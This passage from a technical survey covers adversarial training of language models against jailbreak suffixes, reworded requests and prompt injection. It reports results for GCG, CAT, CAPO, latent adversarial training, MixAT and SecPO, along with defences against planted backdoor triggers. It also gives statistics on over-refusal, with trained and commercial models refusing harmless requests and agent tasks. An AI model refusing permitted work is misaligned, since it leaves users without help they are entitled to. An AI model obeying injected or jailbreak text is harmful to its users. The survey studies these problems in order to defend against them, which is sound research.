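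*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for failures like these. Training minimises the worst-case loss averaged over a finite set of prompts, but users need that loss to be low for everything people might write. A better search makes each training prompt harder but doesn't add prompts missing from the set. A model may therefore resist an optimised string and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. To cover more prompts, the researchers used a model that generates prompts from a given response. For each of about 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and trained on the 16 that worked best.

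### Short strings in training, long strings in attacks

Longer strings give an attacker more tokens to work with, but training on them takes more time and memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues asked whether a model trained on short suffixes would resist long ones.

They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, generated by GCG and four other methods. An attack counted as successful if any of ten responses was harmful. GCG also ran for 500 steps in these tests, compared with 150 in training, so the models faced a stronger search than in training.

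Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all experiments. Many reductions were much larger. A further test on Vicuna-13B gives the rates for GCG on 100 requests:

| Attack length | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 20 tokens | 99% | 30% | 11% |
| 80 tokens | 96% | 67% | 6% |
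| 120 tokens | 98% | 68% | 7% |

Training on five-token strings protected models against equally short attacks but not against long ones. After training on 20-token strings, longer attacks succeeded no more often than shorter ones. Training the smaller models took 12 to 14 hours with 20-token strings and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token strings.

Fu and colleagues predicted that the success rate would depend on the ratio

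√(attack length) / (training length)

For a 120-token attack string and 20-token training strings, the ratio is √120 / 20, or about 0.55. If an attacker makes the string four times as long, the developer only has to double the training length to keep the ratio the same.

The ratio and GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 on all five models. The correlations were weaker for the other four attacks, and on Llama 3 none of them was significant. Fu and colleagues explain that, for two of these attacks, training had brought most success rates close to zero, which left little variation to measure.

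Many formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training length would produce a positive correlation, so the correlation alone isn't enough to identify the square root as the right one. The Vicuna-13B results are more informative. The ratio of the square root of attack length to training length is about 0.45 both for training on 5 tokens and attacking with 5, and for training on 20 and attacking with 80. The success rates were 11% and 6%, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. If success depended instead on attack length divided by training length, a 20-token attack after 5-token training should do as well as an 80-token attack after 20-token training, but the rates were 30% and 6%. The square root clearly fits these results better, although results from one model can't rule out other formulas.

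Training on suffixes also helped against attacks that don't use them. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of DeepInception, a role-play prompt, from 76% to zero. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42%, but it was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes, so longer suffixes didn't improve the defense against it further.

### What a theorem about regression can support

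The square root comes from a theorem about a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the softmax, called a linear transformer. Its prompt is a list of *N* worked examples, each a vector *x* paired with a number *y*. Within each prompt, the same hidden linear rule determines *y* from *x*, and the model has to predict *y* for a new *x*. The attacker appends *M* more examples and can shift each of their vectors by a distance of up to ε.

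Fu and colleagues derive the weights that such training leads to, using an upper limit on the worst-case loss because the loss itself was too hard to analyse. In one dimension, with inputs of variance 1, the trained model multiplies its estimate by

1 / [ (N + M + 2)/(N + M) + ε² · (M/(N + M))² ]

With 100 clean examples and no attack, this factor is 0.98. With 100 more examples that the attacker can shift by up to 2, it falls to 0.50. The model becomes robust by relying less on the examples in its prompt. It would also predict only about half the right value when nobody attacks it, a simple example of robustness reducing ability.

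For vectors with *d* entries, they prove that the worst-case error after training is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor", and M_train and M_test are the numbers of appended examples in training and in the attack. The last term is N² times the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. The proof assumes that the attack isn't much longer than the clean part of the prompt and that ε grows with √d.

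The theorem gives only a loose upper limit on the error. In the one-dimensional case, a model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would have an average error of 0.5, whatever the attacker did. The theorem's limit is never below 2, so it can't prove that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt, let alone that a chatbot will refuse a harmful request. The theorem shows how the limit changes with the two lengths, but the true error could change differently.

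Fu and colleagues give three reasons for comparing the theorem with language models. Tokens enter a network as vectors, as the theorem's examples do. Replacing a filler token with an adversarial one moves its vector a fixed distance, much like the shift limited by ε in the theorem. Both kinds of training also use inputs built to cause errors. But a real model has many layers and a softmax, and its attacker wants a particular output, not just the large error that the theorem's attacker wants.

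The theorem is best treated as the source of a prediction that the GCG experiments then supported. On its own, it would be weak evidence about language models, and later theory has the same limitation. Fu and Wang add an embedding step to the model, and *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) moves from regression to classification, but both still analyse linear transformers.

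## Training on disturbances inside the model

A developer who controls the model can train it to resist trigger strings without finding any. In continuous adversarial training, the developer uses the gradient to find a small worst-case vector, adds it to the embeddings or to a later layer's activations, and adjusts the weights so the model still responds properly.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced two versions for chat models, CAT and CAPO. Both start from a harmful request and shift the embedding of each token to make a particular harmful answer more probable. They repeat this step ten times:

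δ ← δ + a · sign(∇ log p(harmful answer | x + δ))

Here *x* is the request's embeddings, δ the vectors added to them, and *a* the step size. This applies the panda recipe in several small steps. Each token's embedding can move at most ε, which was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length for the three 7-billion-parameter models. For example, the embedding (0.60, 0.80) has length 1. If ε is 0.05, it can move to (0.63, 0.84) but no further in that direction.

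CAT then adjusts the weights to minimise

−0.5 · log p(refusal | x + δ) + 0.5 · log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(normal answer | normal prompt)

This makes a stock refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable despite the disturbance, while keeping normal answers probable. The loss term for the harmful answer has no lower bound, and a similar objective made Jain and colleagues' models repeat "cannot". Xhonneux and colleagues avoid this problem by almost switching off a term once it passes a threshold.

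CAPO needs no normal prompts, because its loss compares the model with its original version:

h = log [p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x)] − log [p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here p₀ is the original model's probability, computed without the disturbance. With β at 0.25, the target for *h* is 2. Suppose the refusal's probability has gone from .10 in the original model to .20, and the harmful answer's from .04 to .01. Then *h* is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and the loss is close to zero. Making the harmful answer even less probable would increase the loss, so training stops pushing the model away from its original behaviour.

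The vectors are essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with CAPO's loss but no disturbance, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40. With a disturbance computed in a single step, it fell by 62.5 points. (WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the same disturbances but gives more weight to the requests the model handles worst.)

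### Disturbing a deeper layer

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the trainer adds the vector to a hidden layer instead of the embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

where *f* is the part of the network before the disturbance and *g* the part after it. They reason that later layers represent text more abstractly, so a vector there may cause a failure that would be hard to find by searching inputs. Some of the resulting hidden states can't arise from any real input. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, since developers don't know in advance which inputs will cause trouble.

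Their version is untargeted, so the vector only has to make the right answer less probable. This would suit strings that cause gibberish or loops, because the trainer needs to know the right answer but not how the output will break. Casper and colleagues tested it on planted triggers and unfamiliar attacks. On an image classifier, LAT improved a combined measure of ordinary and attacked accuracy by 68% more than adversarial training on altered images did. On a text classifier, it improved the measure by only about 1% more than training on disturbed embeddings did. In some set-ups, both kinds of training made a language model more responsive to its planted trigger.

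Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the method targeted, so the vector has to make a particular bad answer more probable. They disturbed four layers at once, each with its own size limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, they combined this with disturbances to the embeddings. The table gives attack success rates:

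| Attack | Original model | Refusal training without vectors | Refusal training with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Request reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of the answer already written | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The true rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge counted were false alarms.

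Training can also use the vector in place of a planted trigger that nobody has found. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models that had planted triggers for harmful answers. They knew roughly what those answers looked like but didn't know the triggers. A separate model scored the responses for safety. One model's responses to its trigger scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after preference training with vectors. The model trained with vectors scored 4.3 without the trigger, so the trigger still had some effect.

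### How much computing it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues compared the computation needed for CAT and CAPO with that needed for R2D2, which updates GCG strings during training. R2D2 uses 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to update one string, while computing one disturbance takes 20. Over the whole training, R2D2 needed 165.6 million passes, CAPO about 553,000, and CAT 234,000, about 700 times fewer than R2D2.

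The reduction in processor time is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) puts the cost of R2D2's 128 processor-hours at $192, while training Zephyr-7B with CAT took about 13 processor-hours and cost $20. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise report over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. A processor can test many GCG candidates together, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, a tenfold reduction makes it practical to compute new disturbances at every update.

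### Why resisting vectors might protect against text

Most disturbed embeddings don't correspond to any token, so it isn't obvious why training a model to resist them should help against attacks made of text. The disturbances allowed in training can also be much smaller than the change from one token to another. If two tokens' embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, swapping one for the other moves the vector by 1.41, which is 28 times a limit of 0.05. The training therefore can't work simply by covering every token an attacker might use.

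One possible explanation is that strings and disturbances do their damage through the same later layers. If both change the same internal features, training against one could protect against the other. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under vector attacks and under GCG. This fits the explanation, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four data points.

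Fu and Wang offer a theoretical answer. In their version of Fu and colleagues' linear transformer, a matrix *W* turns each of the *N* examples in the prompt into an embedding. During training, the attacker can shift each embedding by up to ε. In the test, the attacker can instead shift the last *M* examples by up to ρ before *W* is applied, which stands in for changing the text. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under this attack is at most

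O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σ values are the singular values of *W*, the factors by which it stretches vectors in its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Since ε appears only in the denominator, training with a larger disturbance lowers this limit on the error if *W* stays the same. If every σ is 1, raising ε from 0 to 2 divides the first term by 17.

The one-dimensional case shows how the model becomes robust. With inputs of variance 1, the trained model multiplies its estimate by

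σ² / (σ² · (N + 2)/N + ε²)

With 100 examples and σ = 1, this factor is 0.98 without disturbances and 0.50 with ε = 1, so the model relies less on its prompt, as in the earlier theorem. But training also adjusts *W*, and larger embeddings can cancel most of this effect. With σ = 10, the same disturbance only lowers the factor to 0.97. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing ε makes a model more robust.

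The proof keeps the earlier theorem's main simplifications, using a single layer without a softmax and an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself. It also assumes particular starting weights, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. Real language models meet this last condition, since a vocabulary of 128,000 entries is much larger than an embedding of a few thousand numbers.

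### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang infer from the theorem that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Their method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

β · [(σ₁ − mean)² + … + (σ_d − mean)²]

Fu and Wang compared ER-CAT with CAT on six models and six attacks. ER-CAT had the lower attack success rate in 18 of the 36 combinations, CAT in 13, and the two tied in five. Fu and Wang argue that ER-CAT balances robustness and ability better, not that it is always more robust.

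These experiments are a weak test of the theory. ER-CAT gave the loss on harmful requests a weight of 0.1, while CAT gave it 0.5, so the penalty may not have caused the differences. Varying β from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on the two models tested. The experiments kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so they didn't test the prediction that larger disturbances help. Xhonneux and colleagues did vary ε on Gemma, but their main text reports more robustness with a larger ε, while their appendix describes the opposite.

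### Where the protection holds and where it fails

CAT generally protects well against suffixes, but its protection against requests reworded by another model is evidently less dependable. In Fu and Wang's tests on Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4% and that of rewording from 56.0% to 12.2%. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests on an older version of Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but that of rewording fell only from 90.0% to 77.5%.

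MixAT addresses this by combining vectors with real text. In about half of the training batches, the trainer rewrites the harmful requests using persuasion techniques, then adds the worst-case vectors to the rewritten requests. In the other batches, it adds the vectors to the original requests. Training Zephyr-7B this way cost about $11. Replacing 10% of the examples with GCG strings improved robustness further but raised the cost to about $80.

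*MixAT* counts a request as broken if any attack in its test set succeeds, which is closer to what a determined attacker could do than a separate rate for each attack. Hu and colleagues used a similar measure with a different set of attacks, including prompts generated from harmful answers. The table shows the share of requests that at least one attack broke:

| Training | Llama-3-8B, *MixAT* tests | Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues' tests | Qwen2.5-14B, *MixAT* tests | Qwen2.5-14B, Hu and colleagues' tests |
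|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 88% | 92.5% | 93% |
| LAT | 40–67.5% | 94% | 75% | not tested |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 15% | 77% | 5% | 75% |
| DAT | not tested | 36% | not tested | 18% |

The *MixAT* tests used only 40 requests, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between MixAT and the earlier methods is too large to be chance. The protection largely disappeared in Hu and colleagues' tests, where the generated prompts alone broke the MixAT version of Llama on 77% of requests. Those prompts read as natural text instead of exploiting quirks of one model, which fits their argument about gaps in the training prompts.

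Their own method, DAT, applies CAT's disturbances to generated prompts of this kind. The 36% and 18% are not a fair measure of its resistance to unseen attacks, because DAT had trained on the type of prompt that broke the others. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on the generated prompts without the disturbances, attacks that altered prompts at random still succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with none when they included the disturbances. The disturbances apparently protect against variations on the training prompts, but the trainer still has to supply a wide range of prompts.

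Disturbing the embeddings worked less well against prompt injection. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried it in *SecPO* and found it faster than searching for text but not effective. They instead used another language model to write and improve up to 240 injections for each training example. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 processors. Three attack methods not used in training then succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% against an earlier defence trained on fixed attacks. A new loss function accounts for part of this improvement.

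Chen and colleagues also saved the injections and used them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. Attacks on the trained model had an average success rate of 9.2%, so reusing strings may be another way to avoid most of the computation. In *MixAT*, by contrast, preparing all the attacks on the untrained model raised the share of requests on which an attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B from 25% to 52.5%. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues found their injections while the smaller model was learning to resist them, so the saved set included attacks that worked on a partly trained model.

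## What robustness costs in ability

Training a model to resist trigger strings may make it worse at ordinary tasks. This loss could be mathematically unavoidable, a usual side effect of current adversarial training, or the result of poor methods that better ones will replace. Evidence for one explanation may be only weak evidence for the others. For example, if ten networks lose accuracy after adversarial training, it doesn't follow that every robust network must lose accuracy.

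### A task where accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Every example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability *p*, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each of *d* weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

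Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone matches the label 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak ones to do much better.

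An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is 1 or −1. The panda attack also worked through many tiny changes that added up.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is right on at least 1 − δ of ordinary examples, then against this attacker it is right on at most

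δ · p / (1 − p)

With *p* at 0.95 and δ at 0.01, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have an accuracy under attack of at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% ordinary accuracy and to 95% at 95% ordinary accuracy. A classifier can reach 95% on both by using only the strong feature.

The 19% comes from examples where the features conflict. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and only the weak ones indicate the label. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of all examples can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least 80% of conflicts. The attacker can make the other 95% of examples look like the same conflicts, although in these the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 20% of these examples right, which is 19% of all examples.

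More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself. The loss of accuracy is fairly small here, though. For a simple linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. The limit also depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If some feature were always right and the attacker couldn't change it, *p* would be 1 and the theorem would set no limit.

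### Features, not bugs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs contain similar features, which predict the label but can easily be reversed by an attacker. They picked a random class for each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the photographs looked unchanged and most of the new labels looked wrong.

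A new network trained on these examples alone classified 63.3% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of each class.

The alterations may also have added faint traces of features that people can see. To test whether these explained the result, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which they gave all images in a class the same wrong label. The visible features were now consistently matched with wrong labels, so learning them would lower the test score. The new network still scored 43.7%.

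On this account, an ordinary network relies on such patterns because they help it classify normal photographs. Adversarial training stops it from using them, which would explain a loss of accuracy. But fragile features don't make a loss inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe very similar tasks in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though only robust training finds such a classifier.

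Some adversarial examples don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Repairing a blind spot need not remove anything useful. Glitch tokens look like bugs in this sense, since the model never learned what their vectors mean, and GlitchPatch repaired most of them without breaking any normal tokens. Strings found by GCG may be a mixture of both kinds. Some that forced a model to output Wikipedia sentences contained fragments like "wiki", which are useful for predicting encyclopedia text.

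### Data with gaps between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that image data doesn't look like Tsipras and colleagues' task. They measured how close images with different labels come to each other, taking the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any one colour value:

| Dataset | Usual size of an attack | Smallest distance between training images with different labels |
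|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be fully accurate and resist every change of less than *r*. It measures the distance from the image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. Changing an image by less than *r* leaves it less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from any other, so the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, over three times the size of the usual attack.

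Both theorems are correct because they concern different data. The weak features in the artificial task can take any value, so its classes overlap, with no gap between them.

However, Yang and colleagues prove only that such a classifier exists. It would need access to every possible image of each class, and the networks they trained lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. The same network withstood attacks on 93.5% of its training images, so its robustness largely failed to carry over to new images.

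This suggests that better training could reduce the loss, and one experiment supports that. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to TRADES, a robust training method. On the house numbers, ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in ordinary accuracy between this network and an undefended one shrank from 4.0 points to 2.6.

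Neither theorem is about text. Prompts that need different answers can be very close together, because one word can reverse the meaning of a request. But adding gibberish to a question doesn't normally change the right answer, so a model could in principle ignore the gibberish and lose nothing. An unavoidable conflict between robustness and ability seems more likely for refusals. A novelist and a poisoner may send identical messages asking about a poison, and no model can then help one and refuse the other.

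### Language models that got better

In 2019 and 2020, two teams at Microsoft and its partners found that adversarial training made language models better at ordinary tasks. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned models while adding small vectors to the embeddings, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible. They searched for each vector in several steps and also trained on every intermediate vector, which took almost no extra computation. The average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model.

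Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied a similar method, ALUM, during pretraining. Their loss has an extra term that grows when a disturbance changes the model's prediction:

ordinary loss + α · (largest change in the prediction that a small disturbance can cause)

With ALUM, an adversarial training method, BERT's score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose from 88.5 to 90.8. Each adversarial step takes about 1.5 times as long as a normal one, so Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT for about as long as the ALUM model, and it scored 89.6. About half of the gain therefore came from longer training, and the adversarial disturbances probably account for the rest.

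One possible reason is that adversarial examples act as extra training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. FreeLB's results don't fit this explanation very well. BERT-base improved by 1.1 points on MNLI, a task with 393,000 training examples, but lost 0.8 points on MRPC, which has 3,700.

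The size of the disturbance may matter more. ALUM could change each entry of an embedding by at most 0.00001 during pretraining. For an embedding with 768 entries and a length of 1, that is a shift of at most 0.03%, whereas continuous adversarial training (CAT) for chat models allows 5% or more. Neither team tested its models against strings like those from GCG, and Zhu and colleagues say they set security aside to study ability. So these results show that adversarial training doesn't always reduce ability, but they don't show that a chat model can resist a determined attacker without losing ability.

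### What chat models usually lose

Robust models have often been less accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The study compared different models, so it doesn't measure how making a particular model robust affects its accuracy.

The comparison that Zhang and colleagues ran to test WARDEN comes closer. They took four chat models and measured each before and after several kinds of adversarial training. WARDEN gives each training example a weight proportional to

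exp(loss / (λ + κ))

where λ and κ are positive numbers. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, and λ + κ is 1, the harder one gets 88% of the weight. If λ + κ is 10, it gets only 55%. The program either learns λ gradually along with the model's weights or recalculates the best value at every step.

These are some of the results. Attack success is the average over four kinds of attack, and the last column is the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model answered.

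| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, none | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5.0% | 56.0% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 58.2% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN (recalculated λ) | 12.1% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT with WARDEN | 0% | 57.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 5.0% | 64.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN (learned λ) | 0% | 63.6% | 65% |
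| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN (recalculated λ) | 4.5% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3% | 63.5% | 100% |

Of the 28 adversarially trained models in the full comparison, 25 scored lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge, than the models they started from. The largest drop was 3.1 points, for Zephyr with CAT. MMLU has thousands of questions, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. The three exceptions were all versions of Llama 2, which was already fairly robust.

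More robust models didn't consistently lose more ability. With MixAT and WARDEN, Zephyr resisted every attack and scored higher on MMLU than it did with CAT, which let 5% of attacks through. The test used only 40 attack prompts, though, so the difference between 0% and 5% could be chance.

### Over-refusal

The largest losses came from refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). The Llama-3-8B model that blocked every attack answered only 26 of the 40 harmless requests, and one version of Zephyr answered only 19. Such losses were much rarer than lower MMLU scores, with five of the 28 trained models answering fewer than 90% of the harmless requests.

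This training can easily cause over-refusal. CAT, CAPO and MixAT all apply attacks to harmful requests and train the model to refuse them. The model can lower that part of the loss by learning what makes a request harmful or by refusing more often. Only training on harmless requests, or a penalty for moving away from the original model, discourages the second solution. CAPO relies on the penalty alone, and adding WARDEN to it caused severe over-refusal in Zephyr but hardly any in Mistral-7B or Llama 2. CAT does include normal prompts, yet one version of it with WARDEN still made Llama-3-8B refuse a third of the harmless requests. Neither safeguard is reliable, and WARDEN's extra weight on difficult attacks can apparently outweigh either one.

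Knowledge tests can completely miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The two CAT versions of Llama-3-8B with WARDEN had almost the same MMLU score, 63.6% and 64.0%, but one answered 65% of the harmless requests and the other 100%. Multiple-choice questions about chemistry or law look nothing like the requests a model might wrongly refuse. Developers therefore need to test models separately on harmless requests, ideally ones that superficially resemble harmful requests. This comparison used 40 simple requests, so it probably underestimates the problem.

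Some of the strongest commercial models also refuse too often. Chen and colleagues gave agents 60 harmless tasks from a benchmark called AgentDyn. Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0%, GPT-5.5 83.3%, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, with no added defence, 71.7%. After inspecting the results, Chen and colleagues attributed much of Opus's low score to excessive refusals. On another benchmark, in which every task contained a prompt injection, Opus followed only 2.2% of the injections but completed 58.2% of the users' tasks. GPT-5.5 followed 20.8% and completed 71.2%. These results may reflect a trade-off between robustness and ability, but the two companies train their models differently in many ways, so we can't tell from these figures whether adversarial training causes the refusals.

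### Comparing the model with the right baseline

Chen and colleagues' defence, SecPO, greatly improved security without a noticeable loss of ability. It protects agents against prompt injection, where the agent should ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the user's task.

Each training example therefore has two responses. The good one is what the undefended model writes when nobody has injected anything, and the bad one follows the injection. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on such pairs with a standard loss called DPO:

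m = log [p(good | injected) / p₀(good | injected)] − log [p(bad | injected) / p₀(bad | injected)]

loss = log(1 + e^(−βm))

Here *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is the probability under the undefended model, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as *m* rises, so training makes the good response more probable and the bad one less probable, relative to the undefended model.

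DPO keeps the new model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the injected prompt, even though the undefended model follows injected instructions. SecPO changes only the two *p*₀ terms, replacing "injected" with "clean", so the baseline becomes the undefended model's behaviour on the same prompt without the injection.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the undefended model gives the good response a probability of .1 and the bad one .8 when the prompt contains an injection, and .9 and .001 when it doesn't. Partway through training, the new model gives them .6 and .1 despite the injection. With DPO, *m* is 1.79 + 2.08 = 3.87 and the loss is 0.52, because the model has already improved a lot on a bad baseline. With SecPO, *m* is −0.41 − 4.61 = −5.01 and the loss is 0.97, because the model is still far from behaving as the undefended model does without the injection. SecPO therefore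 gives this example more weight than DPO does. In general, it does the same for the examples in which the injection had the most effect on the undefended model.

Chen and colleagues tested the new loss separately from the stronger training attacks. In this table, attack success is the share of 1,024 examples on which an attacker succeeded at least once in up to 800 attempts. Ability is the average score on six benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following.

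| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: ability | Qwen3.6-27B: attack success | Qwen3.6-27B: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Fixed injections, DPO (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 47.3% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Optimised injections, DPO | 29.2% | 47.1% | 60.9% | 88.5% |
| Optimised injections, SecPO | 12.3% | 47.5% | 13.3% | 89.1% |

Both changes improved security. Average ability was about the same in every row, so the new loss can't be the main reason the models kept it. The one possible exception is AlpacaEval2, an instruction-following test, where Llama's score fell from 23.7% to 19.4% with optimised injections and DPO but was back at 23.7% with SecPO.

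In tests on agents that use tools, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of 80 cases against the SecPO version of Qwen, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% with no defence. Across nine benchmarks, the SecPO version's largest drop from the undefended model was 0.9 points, on school mathematics. All four science and mathematics scores fell slightly, but chance could explain the drops. The evidence is weaker for agent tasks because AgentDyn has only 60 of them, so a real loss of several points could go unnoticed.

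An agent trained to ignore instructions in documents might also ignore useful information in them. In one AgentDyn task, the user asked the agent to check the rating of some shoes bought that day and buy a different pair for under $100 if the rating was below 4.0. The SecPO agent found a rating of 3.2 in the shop's data and bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. It still used information from the tools, even though it had been trained not to obey instructions in their output.

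This defence probably reduces ability so little for two reasons. First, the model learns to produce its own normal answers instead of stock refusals, so refusing more often doesn't lower the loss. Second, the program marks which text comes from the user and which comes from an untrusted source, and Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change these marks. The marks therefore act somewhat like a strong feature that is always right, and Tsipras and colleagues' theorem sets no limit in that case. A trigger string that someone pastes into their own message isn't marked as untrusted, so we can't assume that the same defence would preserve ability as well there. The training did carry over to some gibberish, since GCG, which wasn't used in training, succeeded against the Llama version only 5.8% of the time.

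### Why training on vectors did more damage

To test training on vectors, Chen and colleagues inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injected prompt, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They adjusted these embeddings for five or ten steps to make the bad response more probable, then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Attack success here covers only simple, fixed injections. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

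| Attack used in training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Optimised text | 2.3% | 46.2% | 82.6% |
| Vectors at random places, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors at random places, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
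| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

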